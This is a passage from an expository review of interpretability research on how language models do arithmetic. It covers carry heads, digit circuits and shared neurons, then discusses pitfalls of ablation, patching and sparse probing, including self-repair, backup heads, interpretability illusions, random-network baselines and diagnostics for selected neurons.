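The threshold probably excludes some relevant neurons. Most errors in the keep-only test on addition occur when both numbers are large. Feucht and colleagues suspect they missed neurons with long periods, which would help place a result within a wide range.

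The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Each group writes to directions in the residual stream that represent the sum with the same period. Two neurons have period 2, so they should help the model distinguish odd from even results. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Such a specific error is better evidence for the neurons' proposed role than a fall in accuracy would be.

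The account fits weekdays least well. When Feucht and colleagues patched from weekday questions into addition, the model's sums were consistently four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 and not 1. They adjusted for this in later tests but could not fully explain it. They also didn't study how later layers turn 14 into February, although many errors seem to arise there. In 63% of the month questions that the model answered incorrectly, patching showed that it had still computed the correct sum.

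### Circuits for separate digits

Another way to group the heuristic neurons is by digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modular Arithmetic* that language models use different sets of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. This would be surprising in Llama 3 models, which treat every number up to 999 as a single token and so produce a three-digit answer in one step.

To find the neurons for a position, Baeumel and colleagues grouped sums by the two digits they add there. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both add 7 and 1 in the units column. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which in essence is

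Fisher score = variance between the groups' average activations / average variance within the groups

A high score means the neuron's activation depends mostly on that pair of digits. Like a probe, the score shows only what a neuron encodes, so Baeumel and colleagues also ran a patching test. In a run on 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573.

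The table gives the share of 200 such pairs in which the model's answer changed to exactly the predicted mixture. Olmo 2 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Units patched | Tens patched | Hundreds patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Since 573 is not the answer to either of the original sums, these results are hard to explain unless the groups affect different digits. But the patch often fails, especially in the largest model, and the figures come from whichever of seven Fisher-score thresholds worked best for each circuit. The circuits are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in a typical MLP layer belong to one of them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the models process digits separately, but it does little to narrow down where this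 happens.

None of these sums involved a carry, so Baeumel and colleagues tested carries separately. They patched the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The units digits of the first sum produce a carry, so if the patch transferred it, the answer should be 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, which suggests that the carry comes from somewhere else. This result is partly expected, because the researchers had selected the neurons using sums without carries.

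Baeumel and colleagues also examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each position and layer. Many resembled the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues had described. For example, one in the units circuit responds to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responds to results from 900 to 999. So some of the heuristics may be parts of a digit-by-digit procedure, although this was a small study of activation patterns.

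### Attention heads that supply the carry

In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the carry in Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B, which all read and write numbers one digit at a time.

They patched the information each attention head could read from the column that produces the carry, and selected the two heads with the largest effects on the answer. In these heads, they then zeroed the last token's attention to that column's two digits. This removes what the heads read from those digits and leaves the rest of their output. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table shows accuracy on sums where the carry comes from the column immediately to the right, as in 44 + 28.

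| Model | Intact | Two selected heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |

After the ablation, most of the changed answers were correct except that they left out the carry. Kruthoff saw the same error in small models after zeroing an MLP. Together with the random-head control, this error pattern is strong evidence that these heads deliver short carries.

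Ablation is less informative when a carry has to pass through several columns, because the models often fail even without it. Mistral-7B was right only 30% of the time on chains of length four, and ablating the two heads with the largest effects for that length lowered this to 25%. The heads may matter little, or the model may have lost the carry before it reached them. Ablation lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy on these sums from 81% to 50%, compared with 79% when random heads were ablated.

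Wang and colleagues also raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38% by strengthening or removing attention in the selected heads. But their procedure computes from the input whether there is a carry, then adjusts the heads accordingly. The improvement shows that the heads can control the carry, but it doesn't show that the model can detect when one is needed.

They trained a smaller model, Gemma2-2B, further on sums with long carry chains, and it developed two new heads that worked alongside its original mechanism. One seems to detect how far a carry must travel, and the other attends to the digit where it starts. Ablating either head lowered accuracy on chains of length four from 99.7% to between 50% and 56%, about what the model would get by guessing whether there is a carry. Accuracy on single-column carries stayed at 100% because the model still used its original mechanism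 for those, so a researcher who tested only short carries would have concluded that the new heads did nothing.

### Do different tasks share their addition neurons?

Feucht and colleagues found that four tasks use overlapping neurons. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, reported a result that seems to point the other way. They studied questions about moving one or two steps forward or back in a cycle, such as the weekdays, months or musical notes. For each of seven tasks in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they searched one MLP layer for the smallest set of neurons that could preserve most of the layer's contribution to the correct answer. They then compared the sets using the Jaccard index:

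overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in at least one set

The median overlap was 0.122. Two sets of equal size with this overlap have about 22% of their neurons in common.

Despite the low overlap, activations from one task could often help with another. Desai and Pendharkar zeroed one task's neurons while the model worked on a second task, then filled them with activations from a question in the first task. When both questions involved the same step, such as two forward, the patch restored much more of the lost performance than when the steps differed. The difference averaged 0.651 on a scale where 1 means full recovery. The two sets of neurons may therefore perform compatible computations.

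The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Desai and Pendharkar's evidence comes almost entirely from Qwen. They also tested an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but it gave only ten usable comparisons, and they searched layer 14, four layers before the MLP that Feucht and colleagues studied. The tasks also differ, because Desai and Pendharkar's prompts listed the cycle in order, so a model could find "two days after Monday" by moving along the list without adding numbers.

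Desai and Pendharkar's search may also make circuits look more separate than they are. If several neurons can do the same job, the smallest sufficient set needs only some of them, and searches on two tasks may pick different ones. Feucht and colleagues instead kept every neuron above a threshold, which makes shared neurons easier to find. Only three of Desai and Pendharkar's seven circuits still met their standard for sufficiency on new prompts, so some of the selected neurons may have been useful only for the prompts used in the search.

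A low overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much two searches on the same task would overlap. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits from two search methods on the same task had an average overlap of only 0.16, not much higher than 0.122. Even with one method, circuits for individual examples of a task had few neurons in common. Circuits made of edges overlap more, but Rai and colleagues still found averages of only 0.30 to 0.66 between variants of the same task. Desai and Pendharkar ran each search with three random seeds but do not report the overlap between seeds, which would have been a useful baseline.

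*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared circuits for sums written in numerals and in words across 13 models. The average overlap was 0.145 for English and about 0.07 to 0.08 for Spanish and Italian. Although these overlaps were small, models with more overlap were more accurate on sums in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The trend for Italian was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the correlation could also reflect a general difference between stronger and weaker models.

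Ablation tests more directly whether tasks share neurons, because researchers can remove the neurons found on one task and measure performance on another. Feucht and colleagues zeroed the 28 addition neurons, and accuracy fell on months, weekdays and hours. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, ran a similar test on sums written as symbols, Python code and word problems. In Llama-3-8B, they identified the neurons that ranked highly for all three formats, then ablated either these or the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards. The shared neurons were necessary and largely sufficient for what those MLPs contributed, and random sets of the same size had much weaker effects.

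When the model answered correctly in one format but failed on the same numbers in another, Naganna and colleagues also copied the shared neurons' activations from the correct run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while patching random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that such failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit. But the patch included neurons in the last layers, so it may have carried over the finished answer. The knockout test is therefore stronger evidence than the patching result that the formats share a circuit.

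Desai and Pendharkar's own experiment also contains some evidence of sharing. Before patching, they zeroed neurons from one task's circuit while the model performed another task, and they excluded examples in which this had almost no effect. In the remaining examples, the second task depended on neurons from the first task's circuit, although few of those neurons were in the second task's circuit.

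## When an ablation gives the wrong answer

An ablation measures how a model behaves without a component, which isn't quite the same as what that component does in the intact model. The model may still answer correctly without a component it normally uses, or it may fail because the ablation disturbed something else. Even when the answers change exactly as a circuit claim predicts, a different claim may predict the same change.

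### Self-repair

In the two-copy carry circuit, both copies are always active. Language models also contain backup components that contribute little until another component stops working.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this self-repair by comparing each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. In a 32-layer language model tested on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

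Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. When the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it by less. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that adds 1 to the logit would appear to add only 0.3.

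It is not clear why models can repair themselves after losing a layer, since nobody removes layers in normal use. Earlier work suggested dropout as the cause, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

Backup heads can largely hide a component's role from an ablation, as they do in the name circuit of GPT-2 small. Three heads normally write the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raise their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and introduces a way to search for such backups.

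### Searching for backups

Joint ablation is the obvious remedy for redundancy, but there are too many combinations to try. Conditional co-ablation narrows the search by starting from a primary set *S*, a group of components that the researcher already believes to be important. It then takes each remaining component *u* in turn:

1. Ablate *u* in the intact model and record how the logits change.
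2. Ablate *S*, then ablate *u* as well, and record the further change.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

score(*u*) = size of *u*'s effect with *S* removed − size of *u*'s effect with *S* present

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across all possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model, averaged over prompts. This variance is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

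The subtraction separates backups from components that always matter. If *S* is one copy of the carry circuit, the other copy gets a high score, because ablating it has no effect while *S* is intact but removes every carry once *S* is ablated. A component that matters equally whether or not *S* is ablated gets a score of zero.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name circuit, where earlier work had identified the eight backup heads. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133 candidates, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

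| How the heads were ranked | Chance of ranking a backup higher |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the three primary heads | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The result depends on which heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues repeated the search with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from a similar depth in the model so that removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to 0.40.

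They also checked whether the heads they found do the repairing. After removing the primary heads, they held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so these heads could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads and 0.57 for the eight known backups. The method therefore finds heads that matter for repair, although its top eight are not exactly the known backups.

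The evidence from other settings is more modest. In eight other models from six families, Gong and colleagues studied heads that continue repeated text. Adding their selected heads improved the circuit more than adding random heads in all eight models, but more than adding the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five. Across 12 tests involving four kinds of heads, the scores agreed only weakly with the measured repair (average rank agreement 0.12). None of these tests involved arithmetic.

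The search takes only 284 evaluations of the model for 141 candidate heads, whereas testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296. But the researcher has to supply the primary set, and if that set is too small, the search can miss the backups. Suppose any one of three heads can deliver the borrow in a subtraction model. If the primary set contains only one of them, ablating either of the other two alone has no effect, so both score zero. The researcher would have to remove two of the heads to detect the third.

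### States that no input produces

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is by putting the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. In the carry network, h₁ takes ten values and h₂ takes nine, but only ten of the 90 possible pairs ever occur.

Resampling gives each unit a normal value, but the combination may not be normal. If h₁ comes from 7 + 8 and h₂ from 2 + 3, the pair is (6, 0) and *c* is 6, although *c* is never more than 1 in the intact network. Part of any resulting harm to later components that rely on *c* would be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

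Taking both units' values from the same input avoids this problem, because the values then always form a pair that occurs. But the experiment then tests the two units together and can't show what either does alone. Resampling also requires more runs than using a fixed value. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each test prompt and still found that the effect varied substantially between replacements.

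### Components that every task needs

As Li and Subramani's results suggest, a model that can no longer add after an ablation may have lost something that every task needs, so researchers should test it on other tasks too.

Gong and colleagues compared the eight heads whose effect grew most after the three primary heads were removed with the eight whose effect was then largest. They added each set to the circuit and tested its completeness by comparing how the circuit and the whole model responded to losing the primary heads. The gap between the two responses, in logit difference, was 0.47 for the original circuit, 0.24 with the first set added and 0.18 with the second, so the second set made the circuit more complete by this test.

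But removing the second set along with the primary heads changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the first set did. The second set evidently includes heads with a more general function, which testing only the name task would not have revealed.

Choosing a control task that doesn't rely on the same computation as the task being tested is difficult. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses some of the same neurons for addition and for questions about weekdays. If weekday questions were the control for addition, a drop in accuracy on them would therefore support the circuit claim rather than undermine it. Asking the model to copy one of the two numbers would be a better control, since it involves similar inputs and outputs but no adding.

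### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching a direction can change the answer exactly as predicted even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output:

g₁ = *x*, g₂ = 0, g₃ = *x*

output = 2g₂ + g₃

The first unit has no connection to the output. The second has one but is dormant, since its value is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1:

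| What we patch | (g₁, g₂, g₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| g₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| g₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| g₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction g₁ + g₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch replaces the sum g₁ + g₂ with its value in the other run, which is 5, and leaves the difference g₁ − g₂ at 1, so g₁ becomes 3 and g₂ becomes 2. The patch takes its information from a unit that can't affect the output, and changes the output through a unit that normally does nothing. It works as well as patching g₃ when judged by the output alone.

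This is a particular risk when an algorithm, such as distributed alignment search, selects a direction for its effect on the answer. Makelov and colleagues used this algorithm on the name task in GPT-2 small to look for a direction that represents which name comes first. They searched the layer-8 MLP, which has no significant role in the name circuit, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect.

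| Location | Direction found | Without the part that the relevant weights ignore | Entire activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that doesn't change the MLP's output, and patching the entire activation doesn't produce the effect at all. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. An MLP of this kind has plenty of room for misleading directions because its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

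Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. They argue that networks represent information across many units, and that we shouldn't expect the directions that vary with the input to line up neatly with those that later weights read. They also regard patching the MLP direction as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

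Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that the check for misleading directions also rejects good ones. They removed the part of g₃ that the output ignores and patched along what was left. The output rose only from 1 to 1.8, although g₃ carries the entire signal. However, this result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as in an ordinary patch along a direction, the output is 5. (Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic does not bear this out.)

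The rescaled check accepts g₃, but it also accepts the misleading direction. This network's output responds to only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so removing what the output ignores leaves only the component of each vector along that direction. The small network therefore illustrates the problem well but is a poor test of the remedy. In GPT-2 small, where the MLP has 768 outputs, the check distinguished the two directions.

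Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is more persuasive. To study factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions could pass such a test by making the model give the other answer. Makelov and colleagues guarded against this in the name task by training on many examples and testing on new ones.

A researcher can also patch the residual stream instead of an MLP, since no information at that token position can bypass it. Feucht and colleagues did this in their study of addition, so their results are less likely to have this problem. But it is harder to check for ignored directions in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that every later component ignores, so they considered only three heads that they knew used the information, which they could do only because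 they already had a circuit.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

Many explanations can match a network's behaviour but describe different mechanisms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and is equivalent to addition modulo 2.

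The search found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 possible interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron. In a separate search, the researchers started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could implement them. Both algorithms fitted, and 159 ways of matching them to neurons passed every activation-patching test.

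One circuit can support two algorithms. Suppose one neuron computes "A and B" (the AND neuron) and another computes "A or B" (the OR neuron). The output is 1 when the OR neuron is on and the AND neuron is off. We could describe the output gate as checking for "OR but not AND" or for "exactly one of the two neurons on". These descriptions differ only when the AND neuron is on and the OR neuron is off, which no input produces. We could force the network into that state, but we would then be using behaviour outside normal use to decide which algorithm the network runs in normal use.

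The figure of 85 somewhat overstates the disagreement. The search counted every subnetwork that passed, so a circuit with a superfluous neuron added counted as another circuit. The search also used only the keep-only test, and a knockout test might have ruled out some of the circuits. But neither point explains the 159 matches that passed the patching tests.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (interpreted circuits) rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to predict how many explanations they would have. Competing explanations do exist for modular addition, where researchers agree that the network produces waves of *a* + *b* but disagree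 about how.

Choosing the smallest circuit does not always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this for two interchangeable copies joined by an OR, as in the two-copy carry circuit. Each copy passes the keep-only test on its own, and both are the same size, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between them. If we also require the explanation to predict what happens when we switch on each copy separately, only the circuit containing both copies passes.

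Adding tests never increases the number of explanations that pass them all perfectly, but more than one may remain. Additional tests also require more experiments, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations. When several explanations pass every test, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

### Random networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability methods can produce false positives in neural networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar result in a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Some brain regions seemed to respond because a standard analysis tested a great many of them without correcting for chance.

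The paper relies on earlier work for causal methods. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods for matching algorithms to networks can, in general, produce explanations for random networks.

The first result is weaker evidence of false discovery than it may seem, because a random network that computes XOR must have some way of doing so, and a circuit found in it could be genuine. The proof is a more serious problem for circuit claims, because it implies that a match can succeed without reflecting anything the network learned.

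The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised versions of the network and compare the scores:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible *p* is about 0.01. The paper demonstrates the test on probes, not on ablation or circuit searches.

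Applying it to arithmetic circuits requires some care. A network with random weights cannot add modulo 113, so it has no correct behaviour for a circuit to preserve, and beating it may be too easy. The paper also suggests milder alternatives, such as randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained version. For Nanda and colleagues' model, one could use a version from before epoch 1,400, when it had memorised many of the training pairs but had hardly begun to form the Fourier circuit. If a method found an equally convincing Fourier circuit at that stage, it would be untrustworthy.

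None of this requires training new models if the earlier versions are available, and some of the alternatives add very little computation. Circuit searches take the most, because the researcher must repeat the whole search on each comparison network. Scoring the original circuit again would not show how easily the search finds what looks like a good circuit where there is none.

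## How sparse probing finds units, and what it can show

Before running an ablation, researchers must choose which units to ablate, and a language model may have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Sparse probing quickly finds candidates by searching a layer for the few units whose activations best predict a quantity such as the carry. Probing alone does not show whether the model uses those units.

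### The procedure

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the method for language models, building on earlier ways of ranking neurons. Applied to the carry from the units column, it works like this:

1. Run the model on many sums and record the activations of one layer's neurons at a chosen token, such as the equals sign.
2. Label each sum 1 if the units column produces a carry and −1 if it does not.
3. Set some of the sums aside for testing.
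4. Using the remaining sums, choose at most *k* neurons.
5. Fit a linear classifier to those neurons.
6. Measure its accuracy on the sums set aside.
7. Repeat for other values of *k* and other layers.

If accuracy is already high at *k* = 1, a single neuron is enough to predict the carry. If accuracy keeps climbing as *k* grows, the information is spread over more neurons.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to one optimisation problem:

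minimise over **w** and *b*: (1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*y*ᵢ, **w**·**x**ᵢ + *b*), subject to ‖**w**‖₀ ≤ *k*

Here **x**ᵢ is the vector of the layer's activations on the *i*-th of *n* sums, *y*ᵢ is the label, and *L* is the loss for a wrong or uncertain prediction. ‖**w**‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights. A full linear probe is fitted in the same way, but without the limit on ‖**w**‖₀.

Limiting how many neurons a probe can use makes the best probe much harder to find. A layer of 512 neurons has about 22 million sets of three and 2.8 billion sets of four, and no known method finds the best set quickly in every case.

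The held-out test matters even for a one-neuron probe, because searching through many neurons is a way to overfit. Suppose a model has 348,160 neurons and each one switches on or off at random. If we gave 16 sums arbitrary labels, we would expect about ten neurons to match all 16 labels or the opposite of all 16.

### Choosing the units

The simplest approach gives each neuron a score and keeps the top *k*. One common score is the mean difference:

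score of neuron *j* = |average activation on sums with a carry − average activation on sums without|

In the three-unit carry network, the scores are 3.67 for h₁, 2.67 for h₂ and 6.67 for h₃, so the unit that the network never uses ranks first. The score also depends on scale. If we multiplied h₁ by ten and divided its output weight by ten, the network would give the same answers, but h₁ would rank first. Dividing each score by the neuron's standard deviation removes the dependence on scale, but h₃ still ranks narrowly first (1.64 against 1.56 for h₁). Other scores include mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, and the F-statistic, which is related to the Fisher score that Baeumel and colleagues used to find digit neurons.

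Ranking treats each neuron separately, so the top two may carry the same information. An L1 penalty considers all the neurons together:

minimise (1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*y*ᵢ, **w**·**x**ᵢ + *b*) + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero lowers the average loss at a faster rate than λ. The more common L2 penalty, λ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ², is almost zero for tiny weights, so it leaves nearly all weights non-zero. After fitting the L1 probe, a researcher can keep every neuron with a non-zero weight, or keep only the *k* neurons with the largest weights and fit a new classifier to them.

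Exact search goes further and tries to prove that no other set of *k* neurons would do better. Gurnee and colleagues could afford this only for the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer, and the search often hit its one-minute time limit. They compared the methods by F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the positive examples and raises few false alarms. The table gives averages over models and properties, using the best layer for each:

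| How the neurons were chosen | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The choice of method matters little here, and the fastest one does almost as well as a search that takes 180 times as long. More surprisingly, eight random neurons reach 0.755 (first row). This is partly because Gurnee and colleagues first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference. Still, a high score for a few selected neurons means little unless we know how well random ones do.

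The L1 penalty does slightly worse than the mean difference at *k* = 1 and better from *k* = 3. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated this comparison on data with correlated properties and found that the L1 penalty did better at small *k*, but the mean difference generally overtook it between *k* = 5 and *k* = 10.

### Single neurons and combinations

Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 properties of text in seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did not study arithmetic, but their results show what a sparse probe can find.

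Some properties seemed to have a dedicated neuron, such as one that was active almost only on French text. In the smallest model, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss on French by 8% and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, the same experiment raised the loss on French by only 0.2%, so either the neuron matters much less there or other neurons compensate for it.

Other properties were spread over several neurons that each respond to many unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect the phrase "social security" rather than either word alone. Many single neurons detected it almost perfectly on the probing data, but on a wider sample of text they also responded to a huge variety of other phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else. This arrangement, in which a network represents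 more features than it has neurons, is called superposition.

A probe that needs several neurons isn't always evidence of superposition. Suppose one neuron responds to units sums from 10 to 13 and another to sums from 14 to 18. Neither predicts the carry well alone, but together they predict it perfectly, and each still has a clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking whether the neurons are active on the same inputs, which these two never are.

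The choice of negative examples can also mislead. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. It also responded to section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score much.

### Why use so few units?

A full linear probe can find information along any direction, so it does not point to particular neurons to inspect or ablate. It can also memorise its training data. On Llama-3-8B's residual stream, it has a weight for each of the 4,096 entries, which is enough to fit practically any labelling of 1,000 sums, including a random one. A one-neuron probe has only one weight and a cut-off, so it can memorise far less.

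But a sparse probe can miss information that is present. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition model, the waves of *a* + *b* lie along weighted combinations of many neurons, so a probe limited to two or three neurons could fail to find them. Limiting a probe to a few entries of the residual stream makes even less sense, because individual entries have no special status. This helps explain why most probing studies of arithmetic, which examine the stream, use full probes.

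A sparse probe also tends to leave out redundant neurons, since a second copy of a carry neuron adds no information beyond the first. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeatedly removing the selected neurons from the data and searching again until accuracy falls.

### What else can produce high accuracy

Researchers should first check how well a probe would do by guessing. When three long numbers are added, the carry into a middle column is 1 about two-thirds of the time, while 0 and 2 each occur about a sixth of the time, so a probe that always predicted 1 would be right 67% of the time. Researchers can remove this advantage by balancing the classes.

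The base rate may also vary between token positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict from a hidden state whether a model will succeed. Some positions have higher success rates, so such a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

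A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels can do no better on new examples than the base rate. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used such probes as controls on networks trained to track parity, which amounts to addition modulo 2. The controls stayed at 50% accuracy, while probes trained on the true labels reached at least 99.97%.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder control in which the random labels are consistent. They gave each word a fixed random label that was the same wherever the word appeared. For addition, we could give each first number a random label and keep it for every sum that starts with that number. A probe can then do well on new sums by memorising numbers. The measure is

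selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

In one comparison, a layer of the early language model ELMo predicted parts of speech about as accurately as a random representation did, but with much higher selectivity.

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that the probes were substantially less accurate on the control labels when applied to an untrained model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. Low selectivity could mean that the probe memorises easily, or that the network makes each word easy to identify.

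Untrained networks are a useful control. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes decoded a lot of information from random features. This happens because a network with random weights still passes on much of its input, and a probe can learn to do some of the remaining computation.

For arithmetic we can work out how much of the work a linear probe could do. Let the tens digits of two numbers be *a*₁ and *b*₁ and their units digits *a*₀ and *b*₀. The tens column produces a carry exactly when

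10(*a*₁ + *b*₁) + (*a*₀ + *b*₀) ≥ 100

This is a weighted sum with a cut-off, which is what a linear classifier computes. The same holds for every other column, so a linear probe given only the input digits could predict every carry with 100% accuracy, even through a long cascade. We should therefore expect near-perfect probe accuracy on carries at any layer that holds both numbers in a suitable form, whether or not the model has computed a carry.

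If a linear probe can read the answer's units digit for every sum, something before the probe must have combined the two numbers nonlinearly. Otherwise, the probe's preference for 0 over 5 would be a constant plus one contribution from each input digit. The sums 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 end in 0, while 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 end in 5. Both pairs use the same digits, so the probe's preferences would add up to the same total for each pair. To read all four sums correctly, it would need a positive total for the first pair and a negative total for the second, which is impossible.

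### Five diagnostics for selected neurons

Even an accurate probe may use neurons that were selected almost arbitrarily. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) developed five tests for this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, and applied them to a claim from *H-Neurons* (2025) that a small set of neurons detects and influences a language model's hallucinations, or false answers.

They worked with Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons, and a medical version called MedGemma. They asked each question ten times and kept only those the model got right every time or wrong every time. Then they trained an L1 probe to tell the two kinds apart from the neurons' contributions to the residual stream, and counted every neuron with a non-zero weight as selected. This selected four to nine neurons in Gemma on each of three question sets. The probes worked very well on biomedical questions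 (AUROC 0.974), fairly well on trivia (0.811) and poorly on questions from web searches (0.628).

Three of the diagnostics examine the selection itself. The trivia column comes from a repeat run that selected ten neurons.

| Diagnostic | Cause for concern | Trivia | Biomedical | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | Over about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
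| Average Jaccard overlap between selections from resampled data | Under 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share also among the top neurons of an L2 probe | Under 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

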